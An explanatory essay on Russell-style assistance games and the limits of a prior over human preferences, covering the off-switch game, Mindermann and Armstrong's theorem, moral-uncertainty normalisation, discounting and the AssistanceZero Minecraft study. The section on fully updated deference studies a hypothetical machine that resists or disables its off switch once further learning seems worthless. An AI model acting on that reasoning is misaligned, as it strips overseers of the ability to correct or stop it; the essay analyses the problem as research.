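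People give unreliable answers more than 1.2 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects, for example, reversed 14 per cent of their strict rankings of gambles when they had to choose. But in Neth's formula, Harriet misleads Robbie as often about a hotel she would love as about one she would barely notice. If she instead answers at random when the booking is worth between −5 and 5 to her, and correctly otherwise, she is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Asking is then worth about 40.4, which is still better than booking at once, because she makes mistakes only about bookings that hardly matter to her.

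Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If Robbie's beliefs about the plan's worth form a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of asking is:

*σ*² × (average responsiveness of her answer) − |*μ*| × P(she overrules his best guess)

Responsiveness is how much a person's chance of approving a plan rises when the plan gets slightly better. If she presses the off switch at random, her responsiveness is zero and asking her can only do harm. For example, suppose a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would have little to do with how well the car was driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler one.

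A prior that includes extreme dislikes makes asking more attractive. Suppose Robbie keeps the range of −10 to 90 but adds a 1 per cent chance that the booking would be a disaster worth −1,000. With 2 per cent of answers misleading, booking at once is now worth 29.6 and asking is worth 39.1. Full support gives only partial protection against Neth's objection, because for any rate of misleading answers above zero, a sufficiently confident prior will stop Robbie from asking. Neth concludes that designers who hoped to avoid specifying Harriet's preferences now have to specify a suitable prior over them, which is presumably just as hard.

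Designers can't avoid this by making the prior as wide as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to accept oversight but less useful, and this loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### When there is nothing left to learn

In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky objects that a machine's reason to defer disappears as it learns. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer tries to switch it off.

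Suppose the machine concludes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, and that the two are equally likely. Making half of each would score 50 in either case. If people switched the machine off and did the work themselves, they would score 60, because they know which they want. Given only these two options, the machine should let them switch it off. But it could also stop them from reaching the switch, find out which they want, and make that. If it is more capable than people and would score 90 this way, it should resist being switched off.

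Once the machine has gathered all the evidence worth having, its remaining uncertainty no longer makes it defer. It maximises the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, just as it would maximise a fixed objective. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself now. Designers might try to prevent this by making the machine believe it can't learn what people want by observing them. Arbital explains that this fails because the machine's reason to defer was that it expected people to act on knowledge it lacked. If their actions reflect that knowledge, the machine can learn from them.

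Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, use those sources and then decide what to do.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell objected that the machine in the example could end up so badly wrong only if its prior gave probability zero to everything except coloured office supplies. He added that staying switched on to observe people is itself an action, and that the machine should ask before doing it unless it is certain it would do no harm. He also thought a near miss would be tolerable, since people would probably still be served far better by a machine whose objective gave them 99.9 per cent of what they could have had than by their own efforts.

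Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also claimed that every learning rule anyone can currently state would settle on an average far from human values, and that maximising this average would destroy everything people care about. The second claim is much stronger than the point about deference, and he gave no proof of it.

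Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised *Human Compatible* for his *Alignment Newsletter*, thinks the argument matters only if the machine's beliefs about people's preferences are wrong. A machine with correct beliefs would know that people don't want to die, and would act accordingly even if nobody could switch it off. He also thinks it wouldn't be catastrophic for a machine to disable its switch if it then did nothing until it understood why people wanted to use the switch. But Shah also describes a paper by Ryan Carey, who argues that a shutdown button should work even if the machine's beliefs are wrong, because it is a last resort for when everything else has failed.

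Russell is right about the example, because a prior limited to office supplies breaks Cromwell's rule. But Yudkowsky's argument also works if the prior gives the true preferences a positive probability and no evidence can distinguish them from a false alternative.

### Different preferences, same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that such alternatives always exist unless we make assumptions about how people decide. They suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, and must work out both what that person wants and the procedure, including all biases, that turns those wants into actions. Any pair of wants and procedure that produces the person's behaviour fits the evidence perfectly.

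Suppose Harriet usually picks sausage pizza, never picks pineapple, and occasionally takes plain by mistake. Here are four pairs that fit.

| What she wants | How she decides | What a machine that believed this would bring her |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage most, pineapple least | Sensibly, with a few slips | Sausage |
| Pineapple most, sausage least | She aims for what she wants least, with a few slips | Pineapple |
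| Nothing in particular | By a fixed routine | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does, slips included | Perfectly | Whatever she would have picked |

The proof that any wants can fit Harriet's behaviour is short. We can pair any wants with a procedure that ignores them and always produces what she actually does. More observation won't help, since the observer already knows everything she would do. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier result about how much a machine could lose by acting in such ignorance. Whatever it does, it falls short of the best plan for some wants consistent with the evidence by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

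Scientists often prefer the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If we have a program for the sensible pair, we can use it to compute Harriet's behaviour, then add a line that either calls this behaviour a fixed routine or makes it the thing she wants. The two odd pairs at the bottom of the table are therefore always among the simplest, to within a small constant. Reversing the sensible pair takes only two minus signs, one for her wants and one for her procedure, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

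These results assume a programming language in which such additions are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair had the shortest program, but choosing that language would amount to making an assumption about people.

Mindermann and Armstrong also think that the sensible pair is much more complex than the odd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. If it is false, the sensible pair may be as simple as any other, but it will still be no simpler than its reversal.

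Cromwell's rule helps little here. Suppose Robbie assigns 60 per cent probability to the sensible pair and 40 per cent to the reversed one. Both predict exactly the same behaviour, so no observation changes these probabilities. If sausage is worth 1 on the sensible reading and −1 on the reversed one, he values it at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and brings it. If he had started with the probabilities the other way round, he would value it at −0.2 and never bring it. With equal probabilities, he would value everything at 0 and have no reason to do anything. All three cases satisfy Cromwell's rule, since neither pair has a probability of zero, yet what Robbie does depends entirely on his starting probabilities.

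Armstrong concludes in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, and that almost the whole problem lies in the assumption that connects preferences to behaviour. Assistance games usually assume that a person knows what she wants and pursues it, apart from random mistakes. Armstrong objects that, under this assumption, a machine could give her heroin, see her ask for more, and conclude that it was satisfying her preferences.

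Shah replies in the comments that a machine playing the game optimally would not set out to rig its learning in this way. In the model, Harriet's preferences are fixed from the start, and a consistent Bayesian can't expect evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it has chosen in advance. But he accepts that the machine might try heroin to see whether she likes it, take her craving as a sign that she does, and carry on. He also agrees that whoever sets up the game must commit to some connection between preferences and behaviour.

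### Russell's reply

Russell responded to Mindermann and Armstrong's result in the October 2019 interview. He said it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game he played, but was so perversely irrational that he kept finding the best moves and looked delighted when he won. Russell traces the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on radical interpretation and is not troubled by it, because he thinks it makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigned whenever he could checkmate his opponent with one obvious move, nobody would say he really wanted to win.

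Russell's solution is to assume "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. If someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, we should conclude that they prefer the money. We can then work from easy cases like this to harder ones.

This sensible assumption excludes the Harriet who secretly wants pineapple, since choosing a pizza takes no calculation, and also the Harriet who wants nothing in particular. It doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, because it is the kind of assumption they say we need. They observe that people often agree about what others want, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Russell thinks the disagreement may be one of emphasis.

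Assuming minimal rationality doesn't rule out a Harriet who wants to do exactly what she does, because she makes the obvious choice every time. We need a further assumption, as Russell's example of the Go champion Lee Sedol shows. Lee made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, so an observer who thought him perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. We avoid this conclusion by assuming that he wanted the same thing in hard positions as in easy ones but couldn't calculate how to get it.

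### Where no choice is obvious

Minimal rationality covers some preferences about the distant future. Russell counts what people say as behaviour. So when Harriet immediately answers that she prefers Towns to Camps, Robbie can treat her answer much like the choice of money over coal, although she gives up nothing by answering.

Her choice between Towns and Confluence isn't obvious and may depend on the wording. Working outwards from easy cases helps less here than it did with Lee, because her difficulty is with the goal itself rather than how to reach it. Robbie could see her choose companionship over money a hundred times and still not know whether she counts merging with another mind as companionship.

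Her behaviour also leaves it unclear how far into the future her preferences reach, even if she never makes a mistake. Two utility functions could agree about everything up to the year 2200, with one giving every later year the same weight as the years before it and the other giving later years no weight. Her pension and her decision to protect the orchid meadow until 2150 fit both functions. To tell them apart, Robbie would have to see her give something up for a benefit that she expects after 2200. She might do this by paying for safer storage of nuclear waste, but few people face many such choices. If she declines, the reason may be that she doubts the benefits, as in the surveys on saving lives.

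Occam's razor is more useful for this problem, because the two functions assume the same decision procedure and differ only in what Harriet wants. A concern that stops in 2200 takes longer to describe than one that never stops. But equal concern for all dates and a constant yearly discount are both easy to describe. People's discount rates in surveys also fall as the delay grows, so Robbie can't simply extend the rate he observes over a decade. The simplest description of Harriet's choices so far may also be wrong about what she wants later.

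In cases like these, Robbie has little reason to ask Harriet. Suppose he gives a plan for Confluence the same range as the hotel in Russell's version, −40 to 60, and her answer is as likely to be wrong as right because it depends on the wording. Acting at once is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 5, so he should act without asking. If his range averaged below zero, he should drop the plan whatever she said. Either way, his decision depends only on his prior, and the off-switch game gives him less reason to consult her about the next thousand years than about a hotel.

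He could instead ask her about small steps whose results she can judge, such as whether two volunteers may share their memories for a day. Her answers would be more reliable, and he would have a reason to seek them. But she might approve every step on the way to Confluence without ever preferring it to Towns.

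## Proofs on what a probability over every possible preference can be

Cromwell's rule forbids giving probability zero to anything possible. Robbie can easily follow it when the only question is whether Harriet hates hotels. But Russell's instruction to designers covers every logically possible preference, and even among three pizzas there are too many possible preferences for a machine to give each one a positive probability.

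### Too many candidates

Suppose Robbie knows that Harriet ranks sausage first and pineapple last, and sets their utilities at 1 and 0. The utility of plain could then be any number from 0 to 1. Since probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, at most ten of these numbers can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a million can have a probability of a millionth or more, and so on. We could therefore list every number with a positive probability by starting with the most probable and working down. But Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an endless one, contains every number between 0 and 1. So whatever prior Robbie has, he gives probability zero to nearly all the possible utilities of plain.

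Philosophers call the principle that everything possible should have a positive probability "regularity". In his talk *Staying Regular?*, the philosopher Alan Hájek shows how much the principle depends on what "possible" means. Russell's wording matches the version about logical possibility, which Hájek considers untenable. Logic alone does not rule out that Clinton is the number 17, but a rational person can be certain that he isn't. The axioms of probability are not truths of logic either, so this version would require people to give some probability to the axioms being false.

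Hájek finds it more plausible to require positive probability only for what a person regards as a live possibility. This would let Robbie ignore absurdities, but every utility from 0 to 1 is a live possibility for him. In Hájek's own example, a dart that lands at random on the line from 0 to 1 could hit any point, yet each point has probability zero. Easwaran describes such cases as propositions that a person can't rule out but for which any positive probability is clearly too high. If Robbie gave a probability of one in a million to plain being worth exactly 0.7, he would have no reason to give less to 0.7001 or 0.70001, and with more than a million such values the total would exceed 1.

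The philosopher David Lewis proposed using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. They give every point where the dart could land a positive probability. But Hájek reports a proof by Alexander Pruss that any fixed set of numbers, with or without infinitesimals, is too small for some set of possibilities. Hofweber replies in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures* (2014) that such proofs rest on a misunderstanding of the role of numbers in measuring probability, and that suitable infinitesimals exist for a set of events of any size.

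Even if Hofweber is right, infinitesimals are of little use to a machine that has to learn. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by an ordinary number. So if Robbie starts with an infinitesimal probability that plain is worth exactly 0.7, that probability will still be infinitesimal after any finite number of observations.

Giving up regularity also creates a problem for expected utility theory. Suppose you are offered a free bet that pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on ½. Its expected value is zero, so the theory ranks it equal to getting nothing, although you might win and cannot lose. Hájek thinks you should take the bet and that the theory needs revising. But he doesn't think this justifies keeping regularity. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, he argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action. In *What Conditional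 Probability Could Not Be*, he proves that every assignment of probabilities has uncountably many trouble spots, where a real possibility gets a probability that is zero, infinitesimal or vague, or gets no probability at all.

A designer could avoid the problem by considering only preferences that some computer program can describe. We can number all the programs, so Robbie could give the first a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Harriet's brain is finite, so a program could presumably describe whatever preferences she has. But this prior causes difficulty when Robbie tries to calculate an expected value.

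### Full support and the truth

Full support is a weaker requirement than regularity because it applies to regions of possible preferences rather than single ones. If Robbie spreads his probability evenly over the possible utilities of plain, the region from 0.695 to 0.705 has a probability of 1 per cent, although each exact value in it has probability zero. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, defends a similar compromise, which keeps ordinary probability but chooses a measure that preserves "enough" regularity.

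Full support is enough when a question has a limited number of answers. Suppose Harriet often chooses between plain pizza and a gamble on the other two, and picks plain with some fixed probability that Robbie wants to know. The statistician David Freedman's *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) proves that a Bayesian learner in Robbie's position will almost certainly close in on the true probability if his prior gives a positive probability to every region around it. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) adds bounds on how closely the learner's beliefs will match the observed frequencies, for any sequence of observations.

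Freedman also proved that the guarantee fails when there are infinitely many possible observations. Suppose Harriet plays the piano every evening, and after each piece she stops with a probability of 1/4. Robbie counts the pieces, and there is no limit to how many she might play. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a prior that gives positive probability to every region around a truth like this one, yet makes the learner more and more certain that the stopping probability is 3/4. Freedman's theorem is more general. For any false hypothesis, there is a prior with full support around the truth that leads the learner to that hypothesis.

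In a simple prior of this kind, Robbie gives a probability of one-half to the false hypothesis that Harriet stops after each piece with a probability of 3/4. He divides the other half among hypotheses that are correct except for a cap on the number of pieces, with one hypothesis for every cap from ten upward. A hypothesis with a high cap is very close to the truth, so every region around the truth has some probability. But Harriet eventually exceeds any given cap, and the probability of that hypothesis drops to zero. If Robbie's prior shrinks fast enough as the caps rise, the remaining hypotheses start with so much less probability than the false one that she exceeds their caps before they can catch up.

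Robbie would have been safe if the exact truth, with no cap, had started with any positive probability and the data could distinguish the hypotheses. Joseph Doob proved in the late 1940s that, under this second condition, a Bayesian's beliefs converge on the truth except in a set of cases to which her own prior gives probability zero. A hypothesis with positive probability cannot belong to that set. So the literal demand, which no prior over all the utilities can meet, would have given a guarantee that full support doesn't.

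Diaconis and Freedman say that Bayesians typically respond to such examples by objecting that nobody would use a prior like that. They answer with examples based on priors that practising statisticians had suggested. In one, a statistician estimates a quantity from repeated measurements without knowing how the errors are distributed. For some error distributions, an estimate based on a widely used type of prior ends up near a wrong value, which is too high about half the time and too low the other half. The ordinary average of the measurements would have given the right value.

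Freedman traces the failures to prejudice about rare events. A learner has seen only finitely many of the possible observations but has to draw conclusions about all of them. One remedy is to build the prior by breaking a stick. Robbie breaks a random fraction off a stick of length 1 and uses the length broken off as the probability that Harriet plays one piece. He then breaks a random fraction off the remainder for two pieces, and so on. Freedman proved that a learner with this kind of prior finds the truth, whatever it is, under mild conditions on how the breaks are made. Robbie can also keep any definite opinions about the first few numbers and use the stick only for the rest.

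These theorems assume independent observations with fixed probabilities. Piano pieces are a favourable case because Robbie can watch the same kind of evening again and again. But Harriet will never choose repeatedly between the same complete futures, and her preferences may change from one choice to the next.

### Rankings that a utility function leaves out

So far, we have assumed that Robbie's hypotheses include Harriet's true preferences. But a prior can have full support over utility functions and still leave out most of the rankings a person could have. Harriet could rank her three pizzas in any of 29 transitive ways if we allow her to leave pairs unranked, but utility functions can represent only 13 of them.

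| Harriet's ranking of the three pizzas | Number of ways | Does a utility function fit? |
|---|---|---|
| All three in strict order | 6 | Yes |
| Two tied, with the third above or below them | 6 | Yes |
| All three tied | 1 | Yes |
| One pair in order, and the third unranked against both | 6 | No |
| One above or below two that she doesn't rank against each other | 6 | No |
| Two tied, and the third unranked against both | 3 | No |
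| No pair ranked | 1 | No |

With a fourth pizza, there are 355 transitive rankings, of which 75 are complete. With a fifth, there are 6,942, of which 541, or about 8 per cent, are complete. These counts don't show that incomplete preferences are common, since most of the incomplete rankings may not match anyone's preferences. In the laboratory, people lacked a ranking in only a minority of simple comparisons. But if Harriet's ranking has even one gap, a prior over utility functions gives her true preferences probability zero.

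More evidence does not help Robbie in that case. Suppose Harriet has no ranking between music and law, or between music and law with £500 more. She picks at random in both cases, but always takes the better-paid law job over the other one. Robbie assumes, as is common in machine learning, that she has a utility function and makes mistakes, and that the odds of her picking one option over another are *e* raised to the difference in their utilities. If he sees each of the three choices equally often, the best fit puts the better-paid law job 1.51 above the other in utility, with music halfway between them.

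| Choice | How often Harriet makes it | What Robbie predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Law with £500 more over law | 100% | 82% |
| Music over law | 50% | 68% |
| Law with £500 more over music | 50% | 68% |

As the evidence grows, Robbie becomes certain of these utilities, although they give the wrong frequency for every choice. A machine that checked its predictions could notice the error, but to explain it, the machine would need a wider set of hypotheses, such as the sets of utility functions that represent incomplete preferences.

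Allowing preferences to change over time adds many more candidates. If Harriet has a complete ranking of the three pizzas in each of ten years, and the ranking can differ from year to year, there are 13¹⁰ possible histories, or about 138 billion. Only 13 of them keep the same ranking throughout, and a prior over fixed preferences covers only those.

If Robbie spread his probability evenly over all 138 billion histories, he would learn nothing about Harriet's future preferences from her past ones. Whatever rankings she had in the first nine years, all 13 would be equally likely in the tenth. To learn from her past, he must assume that some changes are more likely than others, so he needs to know something about how people change.

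### Hypotheses without a common unit

Suppose Robbie has only two hypotheses about Harriet, and one of them is true. He gives the first a probability of 0.999 and the second a probability of 0.001. A plan is worth 1 to her under the first and −10,000 under the second. Its expected utility is 0.999 − 10 = −9.001, so he drops the plan.

But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not fix the unit of each utility function. If we divide every utility under the unlikely hypothesis by 10,000, the preferences stay the same. The plan is then worth 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998, and Robbie goes ahead. He cannot learn which calculation is right by watching Harriet, because both predict the same behaviour. The same difficulty arose in comparing the Harriet of 2022 with the Harriet of 2035. It also affects the off-switch game, where a small chance of a disaster worth −1,000 gave Robbie a reason to ask. The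 −1,000 is meaningful only if all his hypotheses use the same unit.

Some problems supply a unit, as in the game with paperclips and staples, where every hypothesis gives values in dollars and the two items together are worth one dollar. Money is a poor measure over a wider range of preferences. If Harriet hardly cares about money under one hypothesis, everything else she wants is worth an enormous amount of money under that hypothesis. The less she cares about money, the more influence the hypothesis has.

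Philosophers have studied the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) treat a decision between these theories somewhat like an election. The chapter *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting* compares rules for counting the votes when each theory has its own scale and the scales can't be compared. We can apply these rules to Harriet's holiday.

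Robbie has to book one of ten hotels for Harriet. He thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she cares only about having a piano, which one hotel has, and a 60 per cent chance that she cares only about being by the sea, where five of the other hotels are. On each hypothesis, a hotel that suits her has a utility of 1 and the others have 0.

| Rule | Piano hotel | Each sea hotel | Robbie books |
|---|---|---|---|
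| Make the distance from worst to best equal | 0.40 | 0.60 | The sea |
| Count hotels ranked below, minus those ranked above | 0.60 | 2.60 | The sea |
| Make the variance equal | 1.33 | 1.20 | The piano |

The rule of equal distances is Ted Lockhart's Principle of Equity Among Moral Theories, and counting positions is the Borda rule. MacAskill and his co-authors reject both in favour of giving every theory's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread around their average. This is meant to give each theory equal influence before it is weighted by its probability. On the piano hypothesis, nine hotels are worth 0 and one is worth 1, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.3. On the sea hypothesis it is 0.5. Dividing the utilities by these standard deviations makes the piano hotel worth 3.33 and a sea hotel worth 2. Multiplying by the probabilities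 then gives the scores in the table.

The result depends on which options we include. If the four hotels with neither a piano nor a sea view close down, the standard deviation is 0.37 under both hypotheses. The piano hotel then scores 1.07 and a sea hotel 1.61, so Robbie switches his booking to a sea hotel because four hotels that nobody wanted have closed. He could avoid such reversals by calculating the variance once, over all complete futures. But there are infinitely many of those, so someone would have to decide how much each counts towards the variance.

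Gustafsson further objects, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that variance normalisation and similar rules can lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person considers possible. Suppose Robbie books the piano hotel and then has to choose between two concerts, and the two hypotheses favour different ones. With only two options, equal variance always selects the option favoured by the more probable hypothesis, here the one about the sea. Suppose also that the concert matters ten times as much to Harriet as the hotel if she cares about pianos, and a tenth as much if she cares about the sea. On both hypotheses, she gets what she wants only in the choice that matters less to her, so she would have preferred a sea hotel and the other concert.

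Robbie can prevent this by treating the holiday as one decision. To do the same throughout Harriet's life, Robbie would have to set the scales for her whole life in advance, including for choices that neither of them has thought of yet. Whichever rule designers adopt, they decide how much weight each hypothesis about Harriet gets beyond its probability. MacAskill and his co-authors had good reason to look for a principled rule, but Robbie could not learn such a rule from Harriet's behaviour.

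### Expected utilities that do not exist

Even with a common unit, a very wide prior can leave a plan without any expected utility. Suppose Robbie has an endless list of hypotheses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a plan is worth 2 under the first, −4 under the second, 8 under the third, −16 under the fourth and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so the plan has no expected utility for Robbie to maximise.

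In 2007, the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that one important kind of prior rules out the obvious remedy of making the probabilities shrink faster than the stakes grow. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* considers an agent that knows its utility function but is unsure how the world works. The agent chooses a number as input, and the world returns a number as output. The agent's hypotheses include every computable rule connecting inputs to outputs that fits what it has already seen. The probability of each rule is at least as large as the value that some positive, computable function assigns to it.

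De Blanc shows that if the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit, then no untried input has an expected utility. As programs get longer, the largest number they can produce eventually outgrows anything a single program could calculate from their length. The probabilities of the hypotheses cannot shrink that fast, because they stay above a computable limit. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1, or at most −1, to the expected-utility sum, so it does not converge.

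De Blanc's theorem concerns uncertainty about the world rather than about preferences, but Robbie has to deal with both. The theorem also shows a drawback of limiting the hypotheses to computer programs so that each can have a positive probability. A follow-up paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to an agent that chooses between whole policies. De Blanc also considers several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could have a utility function that no computer can calculate, or consider fewer possible worlds. He suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, one that limits how good or bad an outcome can be.

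Bounding utility works mathematically, but it excludes some of the people Robbie is supposed to serve. Suppose Harriet cares equally about every year of a future that will end but could last any number of years. Her utility has no limit, because another good year always adds the same amount. Robbie could describe her preferences accurately and have no way to compare his plans, or he could use a bounded function that gives less and less weight to further good years. He could also rule out worlds in which his actions have enormous consequences, but then he would be ignoring possibilities about the world to keep an open mind about preferences.

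### Not knowing how patient someone is

The problems of scale and of endless sums both arise when Robbie is unsure how much Harriet discounts the future. Suppose he gives equal probability to yearly rates of 1 and 5 per cent. To work out what a distant benefit is worth, he has to average the weights that the two rates give it, rather than average the rates themselves to get 3 per cent. The effective rate is the single rate that would produce the same average weight.

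| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.8% |
| 200 | 0.135 | 0.000045 | 0.068 | 1.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.000045 | practically zero | 0.000023 | 1.07% |

At 200 years, a benefit counts about 27 times as much as it would at a constant 3 per cent. (The rates here compound continuously, so the weight after *t* years at 1 per cent is *e* to the power −0.01*t*.) The effective rate falls because distant benefits have almost no weight under the impatient hypothesis, so nearly all of the average comes from the patient one.

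Martin Weitzman (1998) proved the general result in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. As we look further ahead, the effective discount rate approaches the lowest rate that has a positive probability. He was writing about uncertain future investment returns and how they affect the case for projects such as slowing climate change, but the same calculation applies to uncertainty about a person's patience.

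The patient hypothesis can contribute most of the average weight in the long run even if it is unlikely. If Robbie gives the 1 per cent rate a probability of one in a hundred, it contributes more than half of the weight beyond about 115 years. At one in a million, it does so beyond about 345 years. The exact probability therefore matters a good deal for the meadow's orchids in 2150, but nearly any positive probability is enough for the year 3000.

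With full support, Robbie has to allow for rates arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose he considers every rate from 0 to 5 per cent equally likely. The average weight of a distant benefit is then about 20 divided by the number of years, which falls so slowly that the weights of all future years add up to infinity. An endless stream of equal benefits therefore has an infinite average value, even though its value is finite at every rate above zero. Weitzman found a similar result in a later chapter on climate damage, *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, where even an infinitesimal probability that the rate of pure time preference is close to zero can make the expected damage approach infinity.

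Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes a survey by Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje in which the experts' most common answer for the rate of time preference was zero, with a median of 0.5 per cent and a mean of 1.1 per cent. The experts were advising on public policy rather than describing their own preferences, so these figures cannot serve as Robbie's prior for Harriet. But they make it hard to dismiss a very low rate for Harriet as far-fetched.

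### What the averaging assumes

Averaging the weights requires a common unit. The calculation above assumes that a benefit today is worth the same to Harriet on both hypotheses. Suppose Robbie assumes instead that a benefit in 200 years is worth the same on both. A benefit today is then worth about 7.4 times as much as one in 200 years on the patient hypothesis, and about 22,000 times as much on the impatient one. The average is about 11,000, which corresponds to an effective rate of 4.65 per cent instead of 1.35, so the impatient hypothesis now determines the result. Weitzman could use a dollar today as his unit because he was comparing investments. For Harriet, the present is a natural point at which to equate the two scales, but nothing in her behaviour requires it.

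Weitzman also assumes that the rates are never negative, that each possible rate settles at some level in the long run, that the project is small, and that its success is unrelated to how the economy turns out. None of these assumptions is safe for a machine that can affect the whole future.

Robbie's ranking of two distant benefits can also depend on when he does the averaging. Because the effective rate falls with the delay, if he learns nothing about the rates in the meantime and restarts the calculation later, his ranking can reverse, like the trade-offs in the surveys on saving lives. To carry out his original plan, he has to keep calculating from the original date. He would then be acting for the Harriet who was alive when he started, rather than for anyone alive when he acts.

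Finally, the calculation assumes that one of the rates is correct and stays correct. Antony Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, considers planners who think their own views about the future may change. He proves that they all agree on the discount rate for the distant future, even though each has a different theory of how to value well-being over time. An earlier version, *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, explains the mechanism using planners who give some weight to one another's views. Each planner values next year according to a mixture of the views that people will hold then. Those people value the following year in the same way, so after many years the views have mixed so often that the weights everyone puts on future well-being shrink at the same rate.

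Suppose one Harriet discounts each successive year by 1 per cent and another by 5 per cent, and each gives 10 per cent of the weight to how the other would judge things next year. In the model, the long-run discount rate for both is then about 2.8 per cent. It falls to about 1.8 per cent if the weight is 1 per cent, and to about 1.1 per cent if the weight is 0.1 per cent. Millner proves that as the weight approaches zero, the rate approaches that of the most patient view.

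The lowest rate therefore determines the weight of the distant future only if Harriet's patience is almost permanent. If she may become less patient and then more patient again, and Robbie respects each change, the rate lies in between. The difference between 1.1 and 2.8 per cent changes the weight of a benefit in the year 3000 by a factor of millions. In the repeated studies of households, people's measured patience poorly predicted their patience a few years later, partly because the measurements were noisy. Robbie would need to know how much of the change was real to say how much the year 3000 matters to her.

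## Tests of preference-learning systems and the targets of deployed assistants

People who build working systems avoid most of the problems with priors by restricting the machine to a small world where people can want only certain kinds of things. We can then test whether the machine works out what someone wants, and what it does when the designers have left something out.

### Learning which house someone wants

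In earlier assistance games, the machine had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Their shared score rises by one when either of them places or removes a block correctly and falls by one for a mistake.

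The prior came from Minecraft houses that study participants had freely designed and built for an earlier project. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down the houses that were somewhat too large, trained the assistant on part of the collection and kept the rest for testing. The assistant's neural network learned from the training houses to predict which type of block belongs in each place. It gives every type of block some probability in every place, so the assistant follows Cromwell's rule within this small world and never rules out a house that fits in the grid.

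The assistant is useful because it can guess the roof from the walls, and it can do that only because the houses people build resemble one another. If it had treated every arrangement of blocks as equally likely, it would still have had full support, but it would have learned almost nothing about the roof by watching someone build the walls. Robbie had the same problem when he spread his probability evenly over Harriet's possible histories.

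A standard learning method did badly at this game because most early guesses were wrong and lost points. The assistant learned to build little or nothing, and even the best version completed only 7 per cent of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues did better by separating prediction from action. Their network predicts the plan and the person's next move, and the assistant uses these predictions to search ahead, much as a chess program does. It built 27 per cent of the house, and a simulated partner needed 158 building actions instead of 200. With the standard method, they also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

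The assistant also depends on a model of how people behave. Two of the models Laidlaw and colleagues tried assumed that people build almost as well as possible. These simulated builders finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Assistants trained with these simulated builders performed worst. The model the researchers chose combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions. So even in this simple world, the assistant needed evidence about how people decide as well as a prior over what they want, as we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem.

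Sixteen people then tested the assistant. Each built a house once for practice, then rebuilt it under four conditions in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. The ratings are imprecise with only sixteen people, but the difference between the new assistant and the imitator is well outside the margins of error.

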